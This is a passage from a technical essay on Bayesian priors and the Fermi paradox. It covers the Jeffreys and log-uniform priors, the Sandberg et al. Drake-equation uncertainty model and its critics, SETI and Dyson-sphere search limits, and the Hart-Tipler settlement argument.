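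Two other scenarios would avoid Kipping and Lewis's pessimistic conclusion. In the first, a civilisation is spreading through the Galaxy now, so births and deaths don't balance. Kipping and Lewis reply that the spread would take less than a billion years, so our living in the middle of it would be another coincidence. In the second, civilisations already fill most of the universe, and we arose in a region they have not yet reached. Kipping and Lewis limit their pessimism to technology. A galaxy in which nearly every suitable planet has microbes would fit everything astronomers have observed.

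No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared in print. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which studies "infections" that could spread across the cosmos, points out one limit of the argument. The reasoning does not simply carry over to these infections, because a universe full of them would contain no observers.

A more general weakness is that planets may differ far more than beakers do. Kipping and Lewis reply that there is no particular reason to expect even a wide range of conditions to straddle an unknown threshold. Their reply holds only if the range is narrow compared with our uncertainty about the threshold. If every planet has the same $x$, $F$ is between 10% and 90% only when $x$ is between 1/9 and 9, a range of about two orders of magnitude. But if $x$ varies evenly over ten orders of magnitude from planet to planet, $F$ is between 10% and 90% when the typical $x$ lies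 anywhere in a range of about eight orders of magnitude. Middling fractions do occur in astronomy. For example, the Kepler team's estimate implies that very roughly a third to a half of Sun-like stars have a rocky planet in the habitable zone.

### The Jeffreys prior

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that addresses the cube factory problem. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well an experiment's results can distinguish between neighbouring values of an unknown quantity. If we describe the unknown differently, the square root changes by exactly the factor needed to keep the probabilities the same, so two people who apply the rule to different descriptions of the same experiment will agree.

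For a trial that either succeeds or fails, with a chance of success $f$, the Fisher information is $1/(f(1-f))$. The Jeffreys prior is therefore

$$P(f) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

It also favours values near 0 and 1, but less strongly than Haldane's prior, and its total is finite without a cut-off. Kipping and Lewis credit Jaynes with this version, but Jaynes's own argument led to Haldane's prior, as Kipping's 2020 paper correctly states.

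In that paper, $f$ is the fraction of reruns of Earth's history in which life, or intelligence, would arise. Kipping rejected a log-uniform prior on the rate because his results depended on the minimum rate, which he saw no objective way to choose. He wanted a prior that was "fair", with equal probability above and below $f = 1/2$, and "unbiased", with an average of $1/2$. Haldane's prior meets both conditions, but its total probability is infinite. A uniform prior on $f$ also meets them, but Kipping preferred the Jeffreys prior because it follows from a general rule.

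Being fair about $f=1/2$ is very different from being fair about whether we are alone. If the Galaxy has ten billion habitable planets and $f$ is the chance that one of them produces a civilisation, the dividing line is near $f = 10^{-10}$. For small values of $a$, the Jeffreys prior gives

$$P(f<a) \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{a}$$

When $a$ is $10^{-10}$, this is about 6 in a million. Before seeing any evidence, a person with this prior would bet more than 150,000 to 1 against civilisations being that rare. By comparison, the early start of life gave Kipping a Bayes factor of 13. His prior may be reasonable for his comparison of common and rare outcomes on Earth, but applied to the Galaxy, it nearly excludes one of the main answers to the Fermi paradox in advance.

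The Jeffreys prior also leads to strange optimism about searches. Suppose astronomers thoroughly check a large number of habitable planets, find no civilisations, and then check nine times as many again. A person with the Jeffreys prior will think there is only a $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, chance that the new planets are all empty too, and so a 68% chance of finding a civilisation, whether the first survey covered a thousand planets or a million. However often the searches fail, this person will think that the next tenfold increase will probably succeed. A person with a log-uniform prior down to $10^{-100}$ would, after 10,000 empty planets, put the chance of finding a civilisation among the next 90,000 at about 1%.

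### Where the judgement goes

Jeffreys's rule removes the choice between descriptions of $f$ but introduces a choice of experiment. If the experiment is a fixed number of trials, the rule gives the prior that Kipping used. If astronomers instead keep checking planets until they find a success, the Fisher information is different, and the rule gives

$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f\sqrt{1-f}}$$

For small $f$ this is nearly the log-uniform prior, and it again needs a minimum. Only the plan for looking for life on other planets has changed.

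Kipping later encountered a similar problem. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping 2026) considers a survey for signs of life in which non-living processes can produce the same signs at an unknown rate. With uniform priors on both the prevalence of life and the rate of false positives, strong evidence for life would require at least 12,366 planets, all with positive results. With Jeffreys priors, it would require 44 trillion. Both priors also make a survey very unlikely to find nothing. With uniform priors, a survey of 25 planets has only about a 1 in 700 chance of no positive results.

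Kipping regards this as a bias and proposes a "uniform-outcomes" prior, under which every possible number of positive results is equally probable:

$$P(f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}\sqrt{-\ln(1-f)}}$$

This again applies the principle of indifference, but to the results of a survey instead of the prevalence of life. The resulting prior would be neutral about the number of positive results, but it still gives only about an 11-in-a-million chance that $f$ is below $10^{-10}$. Kipping prefers the word "diffuse" to "uninformative", because every prior affects the posterior to some degree.

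The table applies each proposal to the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilisation. Wherever a prior needs limits, the table states them.

| Prior | Indifferent between equal steps in | Chance that $f$ is below $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $f$ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Jeffreys | The arcsine of $\sqrt{f}$ | 6 in a million |
| Uniform-outcomes | The number of positive results | 11 in a million |
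| Haldane, odds from $10^{-100}$ to $10^{100}$ | The logarithm of the odds | 45% |
| Log log, genome limit | The logarithm of the number of conditions (approximately) | 86% |
| Log-uniform, down to $10^{-100}$ | The logarithm of $f$ | 90% |

None of these priors is neutral in a way that everyone has to accept. Each follows from a rule once someone chooses which quantity to assume ignorance about, but that choice largely determines the answer. Applying the "objective" criteria therefore still requires judgement in choosing the parameter, experiment and limits. Jaynes's requirement that people with the same information use the same prior does not resolve this, because astronomers disagree about what their information amounts to. One may believe that intelligence needs a long list of independent accidents, and another that planets are nearly identical.

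Some choices are still better than others. A log-uniform prior with an absurdly low minimum should be ruled out because no realistic detection could change it. A prior that makes extreme rarity almost impossible before anyone has looked is just as unsuitable for deciding whether we are alone. Among the rest, the best case for a prior comes from chemistry and biology. Lacki's count of conditions and the log-normal prior that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use for the origin of life are at least claims about how intelligence arises, and specialists can argue about whether they are true.

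## Does the paradox disappear when uncertainty is written into the Drake equation?

The log-normal prior for the origin of life comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Sandberg and colleagues gave every factor in the Drake equation a probability distribution. They argue that the silence looks paradoxical only because people multiply seven best guesses without accounting for the uncertainty in each. When the calculation includes that uncertainty, an empty galaxy is one of the outcomes we should expect.

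### A toy model with nine factors

They begin with an invented example. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and the best guess for each factor is 0.1. The chance per star is then $10^{-9}$, and a galaxy of $10^{11}$ stars should have 100 civilisations on average. The probability that it has none is

$$e^{-100} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

so an empty sky would be close to impossible.

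Now suppose that each factor could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. Each factor still averages 0.1, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But the probability of an empty galaxy rises to 21%.

This happens because a low factor shrinks the product more than an equally high one raises it. The values 0.18 and 0.02 are equally far from 0.1, but 0.18 multiplies the product by 1.8, while 0.02 divides it by five. With all nine factors at their highest value, there would be 51,200 civilisations, only 512 times the average, whereas the product can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If we draw the nine factors at random many times, only about 18% of the draws give more than 100 civilisations. Half give fewer than nine, and a quarter give fewer than one. A few draws with very many civilisations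 keep the average at 100, and the draws below one account for most of the 21%.

This works only because each uncertain factor has a single true value that applies to every star. If the factors varied independently from star to star, the variation would average out over $10^{11}$ stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would again be $e^{-100}$.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simpler version in *SSC Journal Club* (2018). Suppose God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none.

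### Two priors for the real equation

Sandberg and colleagues built two priors for $N$, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. The first is based on published estimates, which span about 11 orders of magnitude for $N$, although most sources give only a single value for each factor. The team picked one of these published values at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. Picking each factor separately breaks up the combinations of values favoured by two schools of thought, one of which tends to conclude that $N$ is about 1 and the other that $N$ is about equal to $L$.

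This resampling gave a median of about a hundred civilisations and a mean of 27 million. It also gave a 30% chance that $N$ is below 1, and a 10% chance that it is below $10^{-10}$, a level the team takes to mean we are alone in the observable universe. So even the published guesses, read as a range, make an empty Galaxy fairly likely.

For the second prior, the team chose its own distributions:

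| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| $R_*$, stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| $f_p$, fraction with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| $n_e$, suitable planets per system | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| $f_l$, fraction on which life arises | From a log-normal rate of abiogenesis |
| $f_i$, fraction with intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| $f_c$, fraction detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
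| $L$, years detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

With these distributions, the mean of $N$ is again 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that $N$ is below 1 and a 38% chance that it is below $10^{-10}$.

Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the model and compared it with the traditional method. Putting the median of each distribution into the Drake equation gives 2,000 civilisations and practically no chance of an empty Galaxy. Using the full distributions, with the same medians, raises the chance of an empty Galaxy to about one in two. Lumina also found a 1.9% chance that the Galaxy has more than 100 million civilisations, and those cases account for most of the very large mean number of civilisations.

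### Updating on the silence

These figures are priors because they don't account for our failure to detect other civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues then updated them under four different assumptions about what that failure shows. The last column gives the Bayes factor in favour of $N$ being below 1, which is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

| Evidence | Chance that $N<1$ | Chance that $N<10^{-10}$ | Bayes factor for $N<1$ |
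|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 1.04 |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% | 1.2 |
| No civilisation using the energy of a whole galaxy | 66% | 54% | 1.8 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 230 |

Searches for signals hardly affect the answer, because they rule out only a very densely inhabited galaxy, but the absence of alien settlers affects it a great deal if civilisations would normally spread.

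The preprint contains a mistake in the formula for the third row. If civilisations are scattered at random through a galaxy of volume $V$, the probability that there are none within a distance $d$ is

$$P(\text{no detection} \mid N) = e^{-4\pi N d^3/3V}$$

The preprint gives one minus this expression, which is the probability that there is at least one. With $N=0$, the printed formula would make silence impossible. The reported results change in the right direction, so the calculation probably used the correct formula. Lumina also found that the fourth row's formula wrongly omits $N$, although a version in a supplement to the paper includes it.

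### Where the 52% and the 38% come from

The prior for the origin of life has far more influence than the other six. The team writes the fraction of suitable planets with life as

$$f_l = 1-e^{-\lambda V t}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the rate of abiogenesis per unit of volume and time, $V$ is the volume in which it could happen, and $t$ is the time available. The product $\lambda Vt$ is the expected number of times that life arises on a planet. Its prior is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is one event per planet, and the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude.

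The prior is so wide that about 42% of it lies below $10^{-10}$ events per planet, even though its median of one event per planet seems favorable to life. With this spread, $10^{-10}$ is only a fifth of a standard deviation below the median. If the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude, $10^{-10}$ would be two standard deviations below the median, and about 2% of the prior would lie below it.

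The next table keeps the other six distributions and the median of one event per planet, and changes only the spread.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance that $\lambda Vt<10^{-10}$ | Chance that $N<1$ | Chance that $N<10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| 22 | 32% | 48% | 27% |
| 50 | 42% | 52% | 39% |
| 100 | 46% | 54% | 45% |

The chance of being alone in the Galaxy is already 31% with the narrowest spread, but the chance of being alone in the observable universe rises from almost zero to almost a half as the spread widens. The other factors cannot produce this rise by themselves. Their lowest permitted values multiply to $10^{-5}$, so $N$ can fall below $10^{-10}$ only if $f_l$ is below $10^{-5}$.

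The third row probably also explains why reruns of the model gave different figures from the original. Baak and Snoek got 48% and 26%, while Fodor, in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020), got 47% and 26%. Lumina got 48% for the Galaxy and could not explain the difference even after examining the original code. But the quartiles in Lumina's version, $2 \times 10^{-15}$ and $4 \times 10^{14}$ events per planet, fit a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which is only 22 orders of magnitude. That standard deviation gives almost exactly the figures from the reruns.

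Widening the spread could not raise the chance that $N$ is below 1 much above 55%. Half the prior always lies above one event per planet, and if life is that common, the chance that $N$ is below 1 is only about 10%. The median therefore matters as much as the spread. Sandberg and colleagues point out that raising the median by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, and with their spread the chance that $N$ is below 1 falls only from 52% to about 45%. With a spread of ten orders, however, the same change would reduce it from 41% to 18%. Their result is robust to the choice of median because they chose such a large spread.

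### The case for so wide a spread

Sandberg and colleagues justify the width by considering the three parts of $\lambda Vt$ separately. They say the time during which life could have started is uncertain by at least three orders of magnitude, from ten million to ten billion years. The volume is uncertain by more than 20 orders of magnitude, since life might have needed a whole ocean or only pockets of brine in floating ice. Proteins and nucleic acids tend to break apart in water, so many chemists look for places that alternate between wet and dry. The usable volume would then be much smaller than an ocean.

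The rate could be uncertain by more than 100 orders of magnitude. If the first self-copying molecule needed a long chain of parts in the right order, finding it by blind search could take an extremely long time. The team makes the same comparison with protein folding as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and notes that the rates of ordinary chemical reactions span about 100 orders of magnitude. At the other extreme, life might start readily in any suitable puddle, and existing organisms might eat it before anyone noticed. The team took the overall range to be 200 orders of magnitude, which covers about 95% of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

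Here, $f_l$ counts only life that can evolve into something complex, which is another reason it could be low. All known organisms use nearly the same genetic code, which has barely changed in about $10^{40}$ cell divisions. Other systems for storing genetic information might arise more easily but be too rigid or too unstable to support much evolution. If such systems arise far more often than one like ours, intelligent life could be very rare even in a universe with plenty of life.

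The team thinks the uncertainty about $f_i$ might also span around 100 orders of magnitude, but used a range from 0.001 to 1 in the main model only to keep the illustration simple.

These arguments show that very low rates are possible, but not how much probability to assign them. A bell curve centred on one event per planet is only one way to distribute that probability. Fodor objects that protein folding is a poor guide to abiogenesis, because early life probably relied on catalysts that nobody has identified yet. Such a catalyst could make abiogenesis many orders of magnitude easier, but nobody can say how many until someone finds it. The objection is therefore better at showing that the prior could be wrong than at supplying a narrower one.

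### Objections to the width and shape

Lumina calls the range of abiogenesis rates "implausibly large". The range is so wide that almost every draw makes $\lambda Vt$ either enormous or tiny, so $f_l$ is nearly always close to 1 or close to 0. The prior is therefore close to a coin toss between life everywhere and life almost nowhere, much like Haldane's prior. A second version of the model, which multiplies separate distributions for the rate, volume and time, is like a weighted coin toss, with an 84% chance of life almost nowhere.

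Fodor asked why the team treated $f_l$ differently from the other factors. He gave it a log-uniform prior based on the published estimates, excluding a few outliers, and reran the model. He also proposed a full set of alternative distributions, in which $f_l$ lies between 0.01 and 1 and habitable moons count as well as planets. The table compares the results. Where the critics report no figure for the observable universe, the table gives limits that follow from their distributions.

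| Prior for $f_l$ | Chance that $N<1$ | Chance that $N<10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Second version, rebuilt by Lumina | 84% | Over 50% |
| Log-normal, original paper | 52% | 38% |
| Log-uniform over published values, Fodor | 50% | 0.004% |
| Beta(1, 10), with an average of 9%, Lumina | 23% | Under 0.01% |
| Fixed at 16%, Lumina | 17% | 0 |
| Fixed at 100%, Lumina | 10% | 0 |
| All of Fodor's preferred distributions | 6% | Practically 0 |

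Fodor writes that the paper's main effect vanishes when $f_l$ has a prior like the others. This holds for the observable universe, where the chance of emptiness falls from 38% to 0.004%, but his own rerun gives a 50% chance that the Galaxy is empty. Lumina tried several milder priors and concluded that a substantial chance of an empty Galaxy remains under all of them.

Fodor's preferred range for $f_l$ also has a weakness, because he supports it partly with Lineweaver and Davis's 13% limit, which Brewer showed comes mostly from their uniform prior. Fodor accepts that he can't defend his choices with great confidence, and claims only that they are as defensible as the originals.

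He also argues that multiplying many fractions is biased towards low results, because a fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be as small as anyone likes. A reader replied that multiplying probabilities is not biased. That is correct if life requires several independent conditions, because its probability is then their product. But bias enters when people think of new obstacles more easily than new routes around them.

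Fodor has a stronger example of this. Suppose a chemist proposes a new way for life to begin. An additional route can only make life more common, but the team's approach treats it as a reason for more uncertainty, and a wider prior makes a lifeless universe more probable. The team's prior gives a single route a 42% chance of producing fewer than $10^{-10}$ events per planet. With two independent routes, the chance that both are this slow is $0.42^2$, or about 18%, and with three it is about 7%. The routes may not be independent, since they could all depend on the same difficult step. But the calculation shows that the variety of possible chemistries is not in itself a reason to widen the lower tail.

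### Correlated factors and recycled guesses

The main model treats the seven factors as independent. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015), the mathematicians Häggström and Verendel used a Bayesian model with three unknown probabilities and tried different priors. One was log-uniform down to $10^{-100}$ for each probability separately. Another forced all three to be equal, the most extreme correlation possible. They found that strong correlations can change what the silence implies about where the improbable step lies.

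If all nine factors in the toy model must have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 0.2, the average rises from 100 civilisations to 5,120, and the chance of an empty galaxy rises from 21% to 28%. Positive correlation therefore makes an empty galaxy less surprising. To restore the paradox, a low value of one factor would have to come with a high value of another, so that the product stayed roughly constant. Sandberg and colleagues tested two realistic sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise whole regions, and reported only modest effects.

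A more common complaint is that if nobody knows the probability of life, old guesses about it are not data, and resampling them can only turn garbage into more garbage. The team replies that the guesses represent the opinions of people who have studied the subject, and that these opinions are probably too narrow and too optimistic, since sceptics seldom publish estimates. If even these guesses imply a 30% chance of an empty Galaxy, a range that better reflected the uncertainty and the sceptics' views would imply a higher chance. The second prior doesn't use the guesses in this way, and the team jokes that any garbage in it is "our own garbage, not recycled garbage".

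Fodor checked the sources of seven of the lowest published values of $f_l$ and $f_i$ and could assess six. He concluded that four were wrong, because the number either was not in the cited source or referred to something else. One was an estimate for $f_l$, $f_i$ and $f_c$ together, which its author had derived from the absence of alien probes. Using it in a prior and then updating on the silence would count the same evidence twice. Another was a value that its authors had chosen to be arbitrarily small.

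This undermines the first prior, especially its 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, which depends on some extremely low values. It also weakens the claim that the literature leans towards optimism. It affects the second prior much less, because that prior's lower tail comes from the argument about chemistry.

### Is the paradox dissolved?

A commenter on Lumina's article compares the method to settling an old dispute by lazily giving each side a 50% chance of being right. Some astronomers have estimated that the Galaxy has between a thousand and a hundred million civilisations, and others that it has far fewer than one. Someone who weights the two sides equally will conclude that there is a 50% chance we are alone, without having learned anything about life.

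The description is fair, but it doesn't refute the paper, which claims no more than this. Sandberg calls the result a statement "about knowledge and priors, not a measurement". The original paradox depended on confidently expecting other civilisations to exist, and a person who gives the sceptics a 50% chance of being right doesn't confidently expect that. Restoring the contradiction would require showing that none of the factors can be extremely small. People who still describe the silence as a paradox usually don't attempt this. Some plausible inputs to the Drake equation imply no other civilisations, but *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025), for example, states the problem by noting that "arguably plausible" inputs can imply implausibly many.

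The paper therefore refutes the argument that multiplies best guesses and treats the answer as an expectation. The refutation doesn't require a prior for abiogenesis with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even if life were certain to arise on every suitable planet, the remaining factors would leave a 10% chance that $N$ is below 1, and an outcome with a 10% chance is no paradox. The stronger claim, that there is a substantial chance of nobody else in the observable universe, does depend on the width of that prior. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude gives a 38% chance, while 5 orders of magnitude gives less than 1%. Neither figure is based on observations of the sky. The paper improves the debate over this claim by restating it as a disagreement about chemistry, but doesn't resolve it.

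Silence can be unsurprising even if life is common. Spahn and Teufl let the average time that life takes to begin vary over only four orders of magnitude, from a million to ten billion years. In their main example, more than 98% of habitable planets around Sun-like stars have life by the middle of the star's lifetime. Yet when they also varied the other unknowns, the median probability that we would have received a signal by now was below 0.42. It was below 0.06 if planets typically take as long as the Earth did to produce a technological civilisation. In their model, civilisations last between 10 and 10,000 years on average and can detect one another only within 500 light years, so most never overlap in time with another civilisation within range.

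Fodor's preferred distributions illustrate the same point. Their median is about 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, but only about two million of the Galaxy's 300 billion stars lie within 500 light years of the Sun. The expected number of civilisations in that region is therefore about 0.07, and there is a 93% chance that it has none. Under Fodor's prior, too, we should expect a lack of signals. The prior conflicts with the evidence only if we would expect some of those 10,000 civilisations, or their predecessors, to have travelled here or built something visible from much further away.

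## What does the absence of visible civilisations rule out?

People disagree about the likelihood of the silence as well as about the prior. That likelihood depends partly on whether we should expect to see travellers or enormous structures if other civilisations exist. The silence can be split into three observations: radio telescopes have found no confirmed signal, no known galaxy looks as if someone is collecting its starlight, and nobody from elsewhere has settled the Earth.

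### No signals from the stars searched

Radio astronomers often describe their progress as the fraction of a "cosmic haystack" they have searched, where the haystack's dimensions include direction, frequency, sensitivity and time. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) compares the fraction covered by several large searches to the volume of a hot tub or small swimming pool relative to all the Earth's oceans. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reviews an earlier estimate, which put the fraction between $5 \times 10^{-26}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$, depending on whether transmitters last for 100 years or three billion.

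These fractions would equal the chance of having found a signal only if a signal were equally likely to be anywhere in the haystack, which is the principle of indifference again. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that much of the haystack may have little or no chance of containing a signal.

Limits on the share of stars with a transmitter of a given power are more useful. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reanalysed a survey of nearby stars. A telescope aimed at one star also observes the stars behind it, and a model of the Galaxy put 6.2 million stars in the survey's fields of view. The lack of signals implies that at most one stellar system in 100,000 within about 8,000 light years has a nearly continuous transmitter with an effective power above $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts, which is 5,000 times that of the Arecibo observatory's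 radar. The survey's main telescope could have detected a $10^{15}$-watt transmitter at only about 36,000 of the stars, and a $10^{14}$-watt transmitter at about 1,800.

A limit of one system in 100,000 still allows about three million such transmitters in the Galaxy. The Green Bank estimate of a thousand civilisations amounts to one for every 300 million stars. Even if all of them had transmitters this powerful, the survey would have had a 98% chance of detecting none.

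Most searches look for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces signals that narrow. They would miss transmissions spread over a broad band, as most of ours now are. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for broadband emission from stars within 326 light years. Of 51 convincing matches between a star and a radio source, 50 were known natural emitters, and the other source turned out not to be at the star. But for the median star, Croft could exclude only steady emission at least a million times stronger than the Earth's present leakage. The search would not have detected copies of our civilisation even if there were one around every star, so it gives a Bayes factor of about 1 between that possibility and no civilisations.

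The disagreement fits into one formula. Suppose that $k$ signals reach the Earth on average, and that our searches would have detected each of them with probability $d$. The likelihood of silence is then

$$P(\text{no detection} \mid k) = e^{-dk}$$

*Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) multiplies a log-uniform prior on $k$ by a factor of this form to account for past searches. The factor removes values of $k$ well above $1/d$ and leaves the rest of the prior almost unchanged. Someone who expects powerful beacons will choose a much larger $d$ than someone who expects faint leakage, and so will learn much more from the same silence. In Spahn and Teufl's model, the median contact probabilities correspond to Bayes factors of less than 1.7 against such civilisations, or 1.06 if planets typically follow the Earth's timetable.

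### No galaxies visibly reworked for energy

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by their energy use. Type I uses the energy available on a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. A civilisation could collect a star's light with a swarm of solar panels, known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The swarm would have to release the energy as heat, so a galaxy full of such swarms would be unusually bright in the infrared.

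Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, checked 19,617 galaxies and concluded with 95% confidence that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn the equivalent of at least a fifth of the Milky Way's starlight into waste heat near room temperature. If a fraction $f$ of galaxies did so, the chance of finding none among $N$ would be $(1-f)^N$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/N$. For 19,617 galaxies that is 0.015%, and the published figure is slightly higher because a few of the galaxies had weaker limits. This kind of limit needs no prior, because it is defined as the fraction at which there would be a 5% chance of finding nothing.

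Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on waste heat and could never detect any, because it counts all the infrared light as possibly artificial. The method also discards galaxies with the colours of a starburst or an active black hole, and a heavily engineered galaxy might have the same colours. Huang and colleagues report that keeping those galaxies hardly changes their limits.

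Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each of 129 galaxies. They tested the method by adding simulated Dyson swarms to the data, and could detect swarms that intercepted as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. Including a swarm in the model did not improve the fit for any of the real galaxies. But with so few galaxies, they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms intercepting a quarter of their starlight. Radio surveys give a tighter limit on artificial broadcasts. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most one moderately large galaxy in a million emits artificial radio waves at a Type III level.

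The evidence on single stars in the Milky Way is less clear. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) re-examined nine stars with unexplained infrared light. Two showed significant contamination from background sources, probably dusty galaxies, and three showed weaker signs of it. The other four have no obvious contaminant, but that does not show that they are Dyson spheres.

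### No settlers here

Hart called the absence of extraterrestrials from the Earth "Fact A". *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) treats this as harder to explain than the lack of signals. Distance and poor telescopes can explain why we haven't detected a signal, but a settled galaxy would include the Solar System. Settlers would have had plenty of time to get here. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a traveller at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

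*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) lists the objections that Hart considered, including that interstellar travel is infeasible, that nobody wants to come and that there has not been enough time. He rejected them all. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler based the argument on self-replicating probes instead of colonists. The probes would mine each planetary system for materials to build more probes, so a single civilisation would need to launch them only once.

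Suppose that $n$ civilisations have ever arisen in the Galaxy, and that each independently has a chance $s$ of starting an expansion that takes over the Earth. The likelihood of finding no settlers here is then

$$(1-s)^n \approx e^{-ns}$$

| Chance that a civilisation expands | If 1,000 have ever existed | If 10 billion have ever existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | Practically 0 |
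| 1 in a trillion | Practically 100% | 99% |

The last column comes from Crawford, who notes that if the first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to 1, a new civilisation appears every year and about ten billion have appeared so far. These numbers do not depend on how long each civilisation lasts. Short lifetimes can explain why we hear nobody now, but not why nobody settled the Earth in the past.

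The absence of settlers therefore rules out values of $ns$ well above 1, but it doesn't show whether $n$ or $s$ is small. Someone who believes there have been ten billion civilisations must also believe that fewer than about one in ten billion expands this far. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that so few do because civilisations that attempt exponential growth cannot sustain it, and slow down or collapse. Critics say such explanations commit a "monocultural fallacy", because they require every civilisation to behave the same way.

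A physical barrier would avoid that objection. If interstellar travel is impossible in practice, it is impossible for every civilisation, so their chances of expanding are not independent. Someone who gives such a barrier a 15% probability must therefore give at least a 15% probability to finding no settlers, however many civilisations there have been. Finding none can then lower that person's odds of a crowded galaxy by a factor of about seven at most, whereas it could lower them by a factor of billions for someone who thinks a barrier is impossible.

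Researchers also disagree about Fact A itself. Vidal and colleagues call Hart's and Tipler's conclusion flawed because nobody has searched systematically for traces of past visits. Erosion and plate tectonics would probably have destroyed any artefacts more than four million years old. That period is less than a thousandth of the Earth's history, so a single visit at a random time would very probably have been too early for us to find any trace. But Crawford points out that if anyone had taken over the Earth, life here could not have evolved undisturbed for billions of years. Fact A is therefore strong evidence against permanent settlement of the Earth but weak evidence against brief visits.

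### Extending the argument to other galaxies

Tipler went further than Hart and concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe, as Gray recounts. If probes can cross a galaxy, they might also cross the space between galaxies. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping calculates how much of the universe they would have reached by now. He calls any self-spreading technology that makes a galaxy unsuitable for new observers an "infection". The fraction of galaxies infected today is

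$$f = 1-\exp\left[-\lambda T-\lambda n_G\int_{t_s}^{t_0}\frac{4\pi}{3}\,\chi(t)^3\,dt\right], \qquad \chi(t)=\int_t^{t_0}\frac{u}{a(t')}\,dt'$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which infections start in each galaxy, $u$ is the speed at which they spread, and $t_s$ is the earliest time one could start. $T$ is the time from $t_s$ until today, $t_0$. There are $n_G$ galaxies per unit of volume, and $a$ describes the expansion of space. $\chi(t)$ is how far an infection that started at time $t$ has spread by now. The exponent contains the expected number of infections to have reached a given galaxy. Its first term counts those that started there, and its second counts those that arrived from elsewhere.

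The second term is large because an infection can reach so many galaxies. One that started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light would have covered about 3.5 million galaxies by now. The table shows how few infections it would take to fill the universe. The last column follows from the formula, since going from half full to 99.9% full takes only a tenfold increase in $\lambda$.

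| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Half of galaxies infected if one starts per | 99.9% infected if one starts per |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies | 24,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies | 100,000 galaxies |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies | 100 million galaxies |

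Both starts allow 4.5 billion years for evolution, as on Earth. The later one also allows 2.8 billion years for the first known rocky planets to form.

Kipping's model is deliberately simple, but its assumptions are strong. Infections start at a constant rate, spread at once in every direction at a constant speed, and never stop or die out. Anyone who doubts that probes could keep copying themselves for billions of years can reject the conclusion without believing that civilisations are rare.

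If the assumptions hold, optimists have far more to explain than under Hart's version. With 1,000 past civilisations per galaxy, one in a billion expanding would be enough to settle half the universe at the slower speed, given the earlier start. For the Milky Way alone, the absence of settlers requires only that fewer than about one in a thousand civilisations expand.

The argument is also subject to a selection effect, because observers would find themselves in one of the remaining gaps even if 99.9% of the universe were infected. Kipping accepts that we may therefore learn little about $f$ from our own existence. The same problem applies to Hart's version if settlement of the Earth would have prevented us from evolving.

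### Civilisations that stop exploring

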